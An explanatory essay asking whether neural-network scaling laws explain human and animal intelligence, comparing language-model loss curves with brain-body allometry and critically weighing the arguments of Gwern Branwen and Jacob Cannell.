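# Do machine-learning scaling laws explain human and animal intelligence?

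## Scaling laws in machine learning and in biology

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates some quantity to size. Biologists have used such formulas for about a century to describe how an animal's brain and other organs grow with its body. In artificial intelligence, the term refers to the newer finding that a neural network's errors shrink in a regular way as its builders give it more adjustable parts, data and computation. Some researchers draw the much wider conclusion that intelligence in general is a product of scale, and that human minds differ from ape minds mainly because human brains are larger. Their argument applies a law about computer programs to animals, for which biologists have their own scaling laws. The two kinds of law have similar formulas but relate different quantities.

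### Power laws

Most scaling laws in both fields are power laws. A power law has the form

y = a x^b

where x is size, y is the quantity that depends on it, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their data. The exponent, b, carries most of the interest. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^b, and it does so whether x starts at ten or at ten billion. With b = 1 the two quantities grow in step. With b = 0.5, doubling x raises y by about 41%. With a negative b, y shrinks as x grows.

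Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b log x, the equation of a straight line with slope b. Researchers therefore plot such data on logarithmic axes, where equal steps stand for equal multiplications (10, 100, 1,000) and a power law appears as a straight line. These plots can hide a poor fit, because a point that looks close to the line can differ from it by a large percentage, and many curves look straight over a short enough range.

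### How a network's error falls with size

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which people often compare loosely to the synapses between neurons. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to bring the network's output closer to the examples in its data. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text.

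Loss measures prediction error as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, roughly six operations per parameter per token.

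Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on each of these quantities. They trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on text from web pages. Where data were plentiful, the loss followed

L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and Nc is a constant near 8.8 × 10^13. Loss, in other words, is proportional to N^−0.076. Similar formulas held for the number of tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and for well-spent compute, with an exponent of 0.050. The shape of the network hardly mattered. At a fixed number of parameters, the team could change the ratio of width to depth fortyfold with only a slight effect on the loss. That result bears on the argument about brains as much as the curves do, because it suggests that size counts for more than design.

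The exponent is small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only 2^−0.076, or 0.95, a fall of about 5%. Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 16%. Halving the loss takes about thirteen doublings, or a model some 9,000 times larger. A recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also describes the returns as a few percent for each doubling.

### A floor under the loss

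The 2020 formula cannot hold for ever. It heads towards zero as N grows, and no model can predict text perfectly, because people do not write predictably. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their trends would have to level off. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the limit into the formula itself:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the unpredictability of text, which scaling can't remove. The second and third terms are the loss added by having only N parameters and by training on only D tokens. A fit to more than 400 models gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data.

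Given ten times the compute, a developer who followed Kaplan and colleagues would build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, on a wide range of tasks using the same amount of training compute. Its ratio of twenty tokens per parameter became the usual rule for compute-optimal training, which divides a fixed amount of compute between model size and data to get the lowest loss. A developer who expects to run a model many times has reason to train a smaller one on more text than this rule recommends, since smaller models cost less to run.

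Much of the gap between the exponents 0.34 and 0.076 comes from what the two teams counted. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, showed that leaving out the floor E can make an exponent look less than half its true size. With a floor, total loss should follow a curve on logarithmic axes, and only the loss above the floor should follow a straight line. The teams also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues excluded from N the parameters of the embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. When Barkeshli and colleagues analysed a single set of small networks both ways, one count gave a result close to the 2020 advice and the other a result close to the 2022 advice. The exponent therefore depends on how researchers define size, and the same choice arises with brains, where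 size could mean mass, number of neurons or number of synapses, among other measures.

Later work supports the Chinchilla formula more as a rule of thumb than as a law. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the ratio of about twenty training tokens per parameter held under every interpretation of them. The formula is less accurate at the extremes. Because it adds separate penalties for limited parameters and limited data, it assumes that extra parameters help equally whether data are scarce or abundant. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than this sum allows. Adding one exponent to link the two terms cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *Unified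 Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposed a much more flexible formula that joins several power-law segments with smooth bends. It can follow almost any curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. Its more accurate forecasts of runs outside the fitted data, compared with those of older formulas, are better evidence.

Researchers still disagree about whether the exponents are fixed. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that for current language models they are, at about one third for parameters and for data and one sixth for compute, while the multiplying constants vary with data and design. Barkeshli and colleagues refit the Chinchilla data and found exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, which are consistent with that claim. But in their experiments with two-layer networks, the exponent for parameters was about 0.5 on natural text and nearly 1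 on artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before. The question remains open because those networks are tiny, and Liu and Gore's claim concerns large, well-trained ones.

Scaling laws describe networks trained to perform at or near their best, and a collection of carelessly trained networks need not follow them. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models under many different settings, such as the size of each training adjustment, and kept the best result at each model size. They could see no scaling law when they tried four settings per size, and an accurate one appeared only with 256.

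### Loss and ability

Whether a 5% fall in loss matters depends on which errors the model stops making. The Hoffmann formula, given each model's size and amount of training data, predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and about 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. But Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than 7 points better than Gopher. Part of the explanation is that 1.69 of each predicted loss comes from the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The removable part was nearly a fifth smaller for Chinchilla.

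Another part is that important mistakes can be rare. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced its GPT-3 model in 2020, gives the example of a model that picks "he" or "she" at random for someone named Janelle. Any reader would notice a wrong pronoun, but eliminating this error would reduce the model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, because few characters in a text depend on it. By that reasoning, the last small reductions in loss require the most understanding.

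Small gains in accuracy per step also compound over long tasks. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake. It then completes t steps with probability p^t, and the longest task it can finish with success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task in which models looked up numbers in a supplied list and kept a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for far more steps. The formula is only a rough guide to these results, because the models made more mistakes per step when their context contained earlier mistakes.

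However, loss does not reliably predict how well a future model will do on a given task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Some tasks changed category when a different team ran them with slightly different methods. The analysis reused data from two projects, so the 39% figure may not hold more generally. Models trained on the same data to the same loss do seem to end up with much the same abilities, so loss is a fair way to rank such models.

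### Size against size: allometry

Allometry is the study of how one bodily measure changes with another, and its standard formula is the power law already given, y = a x^b. For brains, y is usually brain mass and x is body mass. On a log-log plot, a sets the height of the line and b its slope. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) describes two long-standing theoretical values for b: 0.67 if the relation reflects surface area, and 0.75 if it reflects the energy a brain uses. With b = 0.75, an animal twice as heavy has a brain about 1.7 times as heavy, so larger animals have larger brains that make up a smaller share of the body.

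Measured slopes differ between groups of mammals. In data on 1,504 species, Venditti and colleagues found that the relationship, which was thought to be a straight line on logarithmic axes, is curved, and that one curve fits better than a separate line for each group. In both biology and machine learning, a simple power law was a good first approximation that researchers corrected after measuring more closely.

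The two kinds of law are alike only in their mathematical form. A network scaling law predicts loss, a measure of how badly the system does its task. The brain law relates one mass to another and includes no measure of what the animal can do. Some biological scaling laws do describe performance, such as running speed, but most of those about brains relate one size to another. Arguing from networks to animals therefore requires a further law relating brain size to some measure of intelligence. Allometry does not provide one, and researchers who study animal behaviour have not agreed on an equivalent of loss.

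Machine-learning researchers and biologists also gather their evidence differently. A machine-learning team can double a network's parameters while keeping the training text and design the same. Biologists have to compare species as they are, and two species that differ in brain size will also differ in senses, diet, lifespan and much else.

### The law and the hypothesis

A scaling law summarises measurements, while the scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple learning systems become generally intelligent when people make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. *The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguishes a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as they train larger networks. On the weak version, which the essay attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers must still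 find the right algorithms for each part of a mind, and scale then makes each part powerful.

The law and the hypothesis can fail separately. Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to divide compute between parameters and data, but their error did not weaken the hypothesis. The hypothesis could also fail while the law held, if loss kept falling exactly as a formula predicts but the network learned only more facts and surface patterns. Branwen raises this possibility and admits to having once found the case for the hypothesis unpersuasive, because although a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, nothing guaranteed that training would reach that loss. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind, largely because it had abilities that no one had predicted from the curves, such as learning a new task from a few examples.

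Kaplan and colleagues made a more modest comparison, with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas almost regardless of what its molecules are like. Their comparison is only about regularity, whereas the strong hypothesis is also about minds. Branwen already included biology when stating that hypothesis, remarking that powerful networks are scaled-up weak ones in much the way that human brains look like scaled-up primate brains.

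## The argument from neural networks to brains

Branwen's remark about primate brains is one sentence in a long essay about GPT-3. Branwen's later writing explains the argument in more detail, as does the work of Jacob Cannell, who has written about brains and AI since at least 2015. Both published mainly in essays and on forums, not in journals. Others have made similar comparisons. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in a 2024 lecture. The cognitive scientists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi argue that what sets humans apart from other apes is a general increase in how much information they can store and process.

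### Branwen's 2020 essay

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis depends on a network design that, like the brain, applies much the same method to many kinds of problem. Enlarging such a network should produce sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on all the training tasks at once. Branwen uses primate brains as a precedent, since on this view evolution has already produced intelligence by enlarging something that worked.

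Unlike the strong hypothesis, the weak hypothesis holds that the parts of intelligence must be invented separately, but both imply that human and animal intelligence differ mainly in scale. As Branwen describes DeepMind's thinking in 2020, no "magical intelligence gland" separates humans from chimpanzees or rodents. On this view, they all have to explore, remember, and work out which action earned a reward, and language and logic are small additions to these shared abilities. A laboratory that could build a rat's intelligence would mostly need to scale it up to get a human's.

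If chimpanzees manage most daily activities about as well as people do, it is puzzling that humans sustain a much larger brain. Branwen suggests that the benefit lies in rare decisions. Anyone can master routine actions with practice, but a single bad choice among millions can put a person in prison or kill them, so a small average improvement matters a great deal if it falls on unfamiliar choices. The Janelle example makes the same point about text. This is a reason why natural selection might favour better judgement, but not evidence that a larger brain provides it.

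### The Master Synthesis

Branwen went further in a monthly newsletter, *May 2021 News* (2021), with one very long sentence titled "The Master Synthesis". Branwen offered it "as a speculation" that would bring together brain imaging, comparisons between species and deep learning. It starts from the general factor of intelligence, or g, a statistical measure of what people's scores on different mental tests have in common. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Branwen drew on P-FIT, a theory that links intelligence to a network of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, and took g to be the total resources a brain can devote to learning specialised skills and coordinating them.

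The synthesis first defines intelligence as running small programs, with a preference for simple ones. A program here means any procedure that turns inputs into outputs.

Branwen then proposes that the best way for a learner to find such programs is to search within a network that has far more parameters than it needs, where small changes to the parameters change the loss smoothly. Such a network contains many smaller networks, a few of which happen to start out well suited to the task, and its output averages over them. With enough scale, the network replaces memorised examples with general procedures, and its outputs approach the conclusions of an ideal reasoner who weighs every hypothesis by the evidence.

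The next clause applies this to biology. Large numbers of similar neurons could carry out the same search using any of several methods with roughly the same effect as backpropagation, the algorithm that trains artificial networks by calculating how much each parameter contributed to an error.

Branwen proposes that a species' flexible behaviour depends on the brain capacity left over from basic tasks such as controlling the body. A large animal could therefore have a large brain but little spare capacity. This is supposed to explain both allometric laws and the encephalization quotient, a species' brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. It is not obvious why a bigger body should need so many more neurons, but Branwen tentatively suggests that large animals need them to react quickly. A wide, shallow network responds faster than a deep one but uses its parameters less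 efficiently, and large animals may be forced into this design because they have to react on the same timescale as small ones. *Portia*, a jumping spider with a tiny brain, would be the opposite case, since it hunts with surprising intelligence but sometimes takes hours to do so.

To explain differences in intelligence between people, the synthesis treats g as real and equates it with the brain's total neural resources, or total compute. These resources depend on the number, density and insulation of neurons, and on the brain's resistance to damage and infection. Nearly every system in the body affects at least one of these factors, so a harmful mutation almost anywhere could lower g slightly.

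The final clauses limit the claim. Brain regions specialise, and how well they work together affects performance on tasks that need several of them. When a task uses only a few regions, or when people score close to the maximum, g no longer shows in the results and task-specific skills matter most.

Specialisation and coordination are matters of organisation, so even this version does not reduce intelligence to size. It also attributes differences between species to the capacity left over after the body's needs, but differences between people to total capacity. The two quantities might amount to the same thing among humans, whose bodies are fairly alike, but the synthesis gives no formula for either and so makes no numerical prediction. Branwen later reused the passage in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* as a summary of the scaling view, while granting that the view is too general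 to explain many specific puzzles.

### Cannell's model

Cannell did supply a formula. In 2022 he proposed that the capability of a brain or network follows its "cumulative optimization power",

P = CT

where C is the number of operations the system performs in each cycle and T is the number of cycles it spends learning. For an artificial network, P is simply its training compute. For a brain, Cannell counted one operation per synapse per cycle, assumed 100 cycles a second, and multiplied by the seconds the animal takes to mature. A cat has about 1.2 × 10^12 synapses and matures in about 2 × 10^7 seconds, so its P is roughly 2 × 10^21. For humans he counted about 10^16 operations a second over the first thirty years of life, or 10^25 in all.

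For the formula to apply, the system must have a flexible, efficient design and learning method, and its storage capacity should roughly match the amount of data it learns from. Cannell's table shows why these conditions are needed. The computers that secured the Ethereum cryptocurrency learned nothing, even though they performed about 5 × 10^28 operations, thousands of times more than a human brain.

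| System | Synapses | Learning time counted | P (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^4 | 1 day | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^9 | 10 days | 10^17 |
| AlexNet (classifies images) | – | – | 5 × 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^10 | 4 months | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | – | – | 5 × 10^20 |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10^12 | 8 months | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^12 | 3 years | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT (plays the video game Minecraft) | – | – | 5 × 10^22 |
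| GPT-3 | – | – | 3 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | – | – | 6 × 10^23 |
| Human | 2 × 10^14 | 30 years | 10^25 |

Cannell thinks that a large brain and a long childhood brought early humans to a threshold at which they could pass on inventions reliably. After that, each person learned from their own experience and the compressed experience of everyone before them, and the amount of useful training data grew with the population. This favoured still larger brains and longer childhoods. He does not think that brain size alone made humans what they are, and has remarked that a human raised by animals would be only a smart animal.

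### Problems with the ranking

The order of the animals in the table looks right, but it is weak evidence for P in particular. Synapse count alone puts the six animals in the same order, so including learning time doesn't improve the fit. Body mass also gives the same order, except that it swaps the cat and the raven. When examples range from a roundworm to a human, almost any measure that increases with body size will rank them plausibly. A useful test would compare species that P and the other measures rank differently.

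Cannell described the intelligence ranking as one that a committee of experts might produce, but no committee produced it. This hardly matters for the animals, since few people would dispute their order, but it matters much more for comparisons between animals and networks. Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans, and withdrew the claim after an organiser of a Minecraft competition for AI systems objected. He then placed VPT between a cat and a raven. The organiser put it well below a cat, arguing that it might have memorised common human strategies and that a game is far less varied than the real world. Opinions differed even more about Gato, a DeepMind network trained on many different tasks. One reader thought it less capable than a lizard, while Cannell thought it closer to a raven, and the table puts those two animals a factor of 2,000 apart.

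The strength of the claim is also unclear. Cannell wrote once that intelligence is proportional to P, elsewhere that P only limits it, and in reply to a critic that the model predicts only a correlation. Proportionality would require a numerical scale of intelligence on which a raven scores ten times as high as a cat, and nobody has one. The claim that P only limits intelligence is easier to defend and fits the Ethereum case, but it allows some other factor to determine how far below the limit a system falls.

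### The forecast

Cannell combined the ranking with the growth of computing power to predict when AI would match various animals. He put honey bees between 2012 and 2016, ravens between 2016 and 2024, and humans between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032. The method goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with brains and arrived at a date of about 2028. In 1998 Moravec predicted that affordable machines would range from lizard to mouse level in the 2010s and rival humans in the 2020s.

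Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, attacks this reasoning in an exchange quoted in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Moore's Law*. He points out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers have 20 watts to use. A machine may differ from a brain in how it uses computation, just as it does in how it uses energy. The exchange also includes an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that training a human-level system would take around 10^33 operations, a hundred million times Cannell's figure. Cannell replies that anyone applying assumptions like Cotra's in the past would have expected primate-level machine vision much later than it arrived.

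The window for human-level AI opened only this year and the 2032 deadline has not passed, so the forecast has not failed. It looks less bold than it did in 2022, because the best systems now outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work. But training compute reached Cannell's figure for humans, about 10^25 operations, with GPT-4, released in 2023. Cannell judged that GPT-4 matched the language areas of the brain but was still weak at planning, creativity and controlling a body. He had allowed for this by saying that a project would need a suitable design as well as enough compute. Even if the forecast proves exactly right, we will learn little about how humans became more intelligent than apes, because AI could reach human level in 2028 whether or not human brains became intelligent by growing.

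### The argument, step by step

Put together from Branwen and Cannell, the argument runs as follows.

1. Artificial networks with a simple, general design become more intelligent as they grow and train on more data.
2. The cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, is also fairly uniform and learns in a general way.
3. The human brain is an enlarged primate brain with no important new parts.
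4. Therefore scale explains why humans are more intelligent than other primates.

The evidence that networks improve with scale is good, although their loss is more predictable than their ability on any particular task. The claims about the brain are more open to dispute.

Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* defends the idea that the cortex is uniform. It contrasts a "universal learner" hypothesis with evolved modularity, the view that the brain is a collection of specialised mechanisms in which learning mostly adjusts what evolution has built. Cannell traces the universal view to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a similar structure throughout. Cannell also cites cases in which one area takes on another's function. When researchers redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, it began to process visual information.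 Some blind people use their visual cortex to interpret echoes.

Critics reply that these substitutes do not work as well as the original areas, which suggests that the originals have some built-in advantage. They add that the same functions appear in much the same places in different people, and that damage to one area can remove a specific ability, such as recognising faces. Cannell answers that the effects of damage fit both views, because injuring a region that has learned a task destroys what it learned. Some behaviour isn't learned, since calves walk within minutes of birth, but Cannell attributes such innate movements largely to the brainstem, not the cortex.

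In Open Philanthropy's *A lightly-edited email conversation*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone distinguishes three senses in which the cortex could be "uniform". Its areas could all perform the same computation, learn by the same rule, or communicate in the same way. He considers the first least plausible and the last most plausible. The argument depends on a common learning rule, because areas could exchange signals in one format and still learn differently. Marblestone also notes that much of the brain's work happens outside the cortex, with the basal ganglia heavily involved in decisions and learning from reward, and the hippocampus in memory and navigation. The speaker in CBMM's *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk at an MIT research centre, grants that the cortex looks surprisingly similar across areas and species but argues against a single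 standard circuit. Areas that look alike under the microscope can still perform different computations, much as two computer chips can look alike and run different programs.

The description of the human brain as an enlarged primate brain comes from Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who counts the neurons in animal brains. Cannell adds two arguments. Other mammals have all the major parts of the human brain, and the genus *Homo* emerged over roughly a million years, or 100,000 generations, which he considers too short for a new part to evolve. These are arguments against a wholly new organ of thought, but they are weaker against small changes to existing parts, such as how they connect, how fast they learn or what infants attend to. Such changes could matter a great deal without being visible as a new structure.

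One experiment suggests that human brain cells may differ in quality as well as number. Han and colleagues reported in 2013 that young mice given human glial progenitor cells, which develop into the brain's supporting cells, grew up to learn several tasks faster than ordinary mice, though their brains were still far smaller than human brains. Cannell conceded that he would not have predicted this, and suggested that the human cells might use more energy, which would be worthwhile in a large brain but not in a mouse's. Whether or not that explanation is right, human brains would differ from mouse brains in at least one way besides size.

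Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if growth affects brains for the same reason it affects networks, and if no other change between apes and humans could explain the difference in intelligence. Whether a version of the argument succeeds depends on how much it relies on these two further assumptions.

### Three readings

The *resemblance claim* is only that brains and networks both improve with size. To test it, researchers need to compare species on tasks that are fair to all of them and apply a phylogenetic correction, a statistical adjustment for related species not being independent data points. Comparisons between people with larger and smaller brains are also relevant. A consistent relationship between brain size and performance would support the claim even if brains and networks worked in completely different ways. Cannell's ranking of animals is evidence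 for this modest claim.

The *shared-cause claim* is that neural networks and brains both improve with size for the same reason. The early clauses of the Master Synthesis propose one such reason: larger systems can search over more possible programs. Cannell proposes another in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He measures an agent's intelligence by how closely its available actions are tied to what it could later observe, so an agent with more influence over the future counts as more intelligent. Using that influence requires predicting the consequences of actions, and learning to predict well takes a lot of computation. This partly answers Yudkowsky's comparison with watts, because computation is part of how a system learns and not just something it consumes. However, it shows only that intelligence requires computation, and a creature could use just as much computation for something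 else, such as controlling a large body.

Evidence for a shared cause would have to show more than that performance rises with size in both networks and brains. If the cause is shared, larger brains should learn more from each example, as larger networks tend to, once researchers account for differences in motivation and senses. If networks and brains arrive at similar solutions, larger networks should also predict brain activity better than smaller ones do. Matching exponents would be suggestive at most, since many unrelated processes produce power laws.

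The *sufficiency claim* is that size and training alone account for the differences in intelligence between species. Cannell comes close to it when he concludes that the human brain is probably not exceptional in anything except P. The claim would be doubtful if two species with similar numbers of neurons and similar chances to learn showed lasting differences in ability, or if humans owed some central ability to a specific adaptation, such as one for grammar or for understanding other minds. Apes raised in human homes are a useful case because they receive much of the training that human children do but have smaller brains.

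Training is the hardest part to measure. By Cannell's figures, the long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many cortical neurons as a human. He says it lacks technology because it matures sooner and lives in the open ocean, where it has less to learn from and few chances to use tools. This may well be right, but if researchers can adjust their estimate of an animal's training after seeing how clever it is, they can make the theory fit any species. To test the sufficiency claim, they would need to decide how to measure training before they look at the results.

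## How brain mass and neuron number grow across species

Elephant and whale brains can weigh up to six times as much as human brains, so these animals would be more intelligent than people if intelligence depended on brain mass alone. Explaining human intelligence by brain size therefore requires another measure of size. Biologists have mostly used either brain size relative to what is expected for the animal's body, or the number of neurons in the whole brain or in the cortex alone. The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of which parameters to count in a neural network. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human in its whole brain, but only about a third as many in its cortex.

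### The encephalization quotient

The psychologist Harry Jerison made the encephalization quotient, or EQ, the standard measure of relative brain size in 1973. It divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass that a power law fitted to many species predicts for its body mass, so an animal with the expected brain mass has an EQ of 1. For mammals, Jerison calculated the expected brain mass as 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3), with both masses in grams. This gives 194 g for a 65 kg person. A human brain weighs about 1,500 g, so the human EQ is 7.7, the highest of any mammal.

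The usual reason for dividing by expected mass is that a larger body needs more brain to run it. As *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* explains, a high EQ should then mean more of the brain is free for demanding mental work. Branwen's Master Synthesis relies on the same idea when it attributes flexible behaviour to the brain capacity left over after controlling the body.

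But EQ is a poor measure of leftover brain capacity because it is a ratio. Suppose one animal has a 10 g brain, another has a 1,000 g brain, and both have an EQ of 2. The first has 5 g more brain than expected for its body mass, and the second has 500 g more. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) raises this objection and notes that capuchin monkeys have much higher EQs than gorillas, but gorillas do better in comparisons of primate cognition. Branwen could reply that leftover capacity should be calculated by subtracting rather than dividing. That would answer the capuchin example, but it requires knowing how much brain a body needs, and the fitted line gives only the average brain mass for animals of that body mass.

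EQ also depends on which species are used to fit the line. Humans score between 7 and 8 when compared with mammals in general, but a little over 3 when compared with monkeys and apes. EQ changes with body mass too. If a lineage evolves heavier bodies because large males win more fights, its EQ falls even if its brain stays the same.

*The evolution of mammalian brain size* (Smaers, Rothman and colleagues, 2021) compares the polar bear with the California sea lion. The two have similar body masses, but the bear's brain is twice as heavy, so its EQ is much higher. However, relative to the regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions, the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions associated with higher cognition. Few researchers have given polar bears cognitive tests, so it is unclear which animal is more intelligent, but EQ alone is not a good reason to think it is the bear.

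### Sutskever's graph

Ilya Sutskever used brain and body mass for a different purpose in a December 2024 lecture at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He argued that pre-training, the stage at which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text, would end because there is only one internet to learn from. He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass on logarithmic axes, in which mammals in general lay along one line and hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) lay along a steeper one. According to the partial transcript in xiyuanyang-code's *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, Sutskever described this as a precedent, an example of "biology figuring out some kind of different scaling", which suggested that AI researchers might find one too.

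He had shown a similar picture in 2017 and suggested a cause. Once other humans became the main threat to early humans, each gain in intelligence raised the standard everyone else had to meet, much as a game-playing program improves by playing against copies of itself.

Like other allometric graphs, this one doesn't measure intelligence. The steeper hominin line shows only that brain mass rose faster relative to body mass, which in machine-learning terms is closer to adding more computers than to learning more from each one. Sutskever presented the comparison only as a precedent, so it may still be useful if hominins really did depart from the relationship found in other mammals.

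### Thirty lines or one curve

Smaers and colleagues tested whether mammals follow such a rule. They collected brain and body masses for 1,311 living and 107 extinct species and searched the family tree for branches where a new line relating brain mass to body mass fitted better than the old one. After checking each candidate with a stricter test, they had 30 groups with different lines. Of the 29 changes between lines, 16 changed the slope, and the rest only moved the line up or down.

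| Group | Species | Slope (95% interval) | Effect on brain mass of doubling body mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals that kept the ancestral pattern | 130 | 0.51 (0.47 to 0.55) | × 1.42 |
| Most carnivores | 178 | 0.58 (0.54 to 0.61) | × 1.49 |
| Seals, sea lions and walruses | 32 | 0.23 (0.06 to 0.39) | × 1.17 |
| Great apes | 7 | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.37) | × 1.17 |
| Hominins | 11 | 1.10 (0.74 to 1.46) | × 2.14 |

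Sutskever was right about the hominin line, which is the steepest of all. But other mammals do not all share a single line. Slopes changed repeatedly, often because of changes in body size. When the ancestors of seals took to the water, their body size came to vary widely while their brain size varied much less, so the line flattened. Among hominins, the variance in brain size is more than six times that among great apes, but the variance in body size is only about one and a half times as great. In both cases, the slope mainly reflects whether brain size or body size varied more.

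The single curve that Venditti and colleagues fitted to mammals offers a simpler explanation for much of this variety. Because the curve flattens as bodies get heavier, a straight line through a group of small species will be steeper than one through a group of large species. The team did find lower slopes in orders with heavier animals. On their curve, brain mass rises about 44% less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. The University of Reading's announcement of the study, *Brain size riddle solved as humans exceed evolution trend*, reports a similar curve in birds. The cause of the flattening is unknown, but the announcement mentions the difficulty of maintaining a very large brain as one possibility.

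The curve can't explain the hominin change, though. Venditti and colleagues compared the curve with a separate line for each order, such as primates or rodents, whereas the hominin change occurred within an order. A curve that flattens with body mass also predicts a lower slope for fairly large animals like hominins, but the hominin slope is higher. In their analysis, relative brain mass changed 23 times as fast on the branch leading to humans as it did on average across mammals.

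Even so, hominin brain growth sped up a trend that was already under way. Brain mass increased on more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased on fewer than 65%, and the trend towards larger relative brain size has lasted over 55 million years. If hominins are a precedent for AI, they are an example of an old trend speeding up at least as much as of a new one starting.

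### A slope through a few hominins

*The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026) measured the hominin slope again with more fossils, including *Homo floresiensis*, an Indonesian species that weighed about 30 kg and had a chimpanzee-sized brain. The slope was 1.27 for seven species of *Homo* and 1.19 for sixteen hominin species, compared with 0.80 for 224 other living primates. The brain of *Homo floresiensis* was about as large as the *Homo* line predicts for its body size.

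The *Homo* slope is imprecise because it is fitted to only seven points. The study reports a significant difference from other primates, but its figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.8 for the slope, which includes 0.80. Leaving out only Neanderthals raises the slope from 1.27 to about 1.47. The measurements are also uncertain, because the brain size of *Homo floresiensis* comes from one skull and researchers estimate the body mass of every fossil species from its bones.

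A larger problem is that some of these species descend from others, or from close relatives of others, so they aren't independent evidence of how brain size responds to body size. Suppose that better food tripled the size of hominin brains and that life on the ground separately doubled the size of their bodies. A line from the first species to the last would have a slope of about 1.6, even though neither change affected the other.

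The data in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) include an even clearer example. Females of *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* both average 57 kg, but the space inside the skull is 969 ml in *H. erectus* and 1,478 ml in *H. sapiens*. Brain size rose by half with no change in body mass, so a line through the two species would be vertical, and no exponent could describe how brain size depended on body mass. A slope through hominins can show that brains grew proportionally more than bodies and that this was unusual among primates, but not that there was a single cause or that a new scaling law replaced an old one.

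The measured slope may also depend on how long ago species separated. If bodies evolve quickly and brains follow slowly, recently separated species will differ more in body than in brain. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, looked for this lag by reanalysing pairs of living primates that an earlier team had used to argue against it. For each pair, Dunbar compared the difference in brain mass with the difference predicted from body mass, then related the discrepancy to the time since the two species split. With newer dates for the splits, brain size did seem to lag behind body size at first. Among monkeys and apes, brains then caught up and grew past the expected size.

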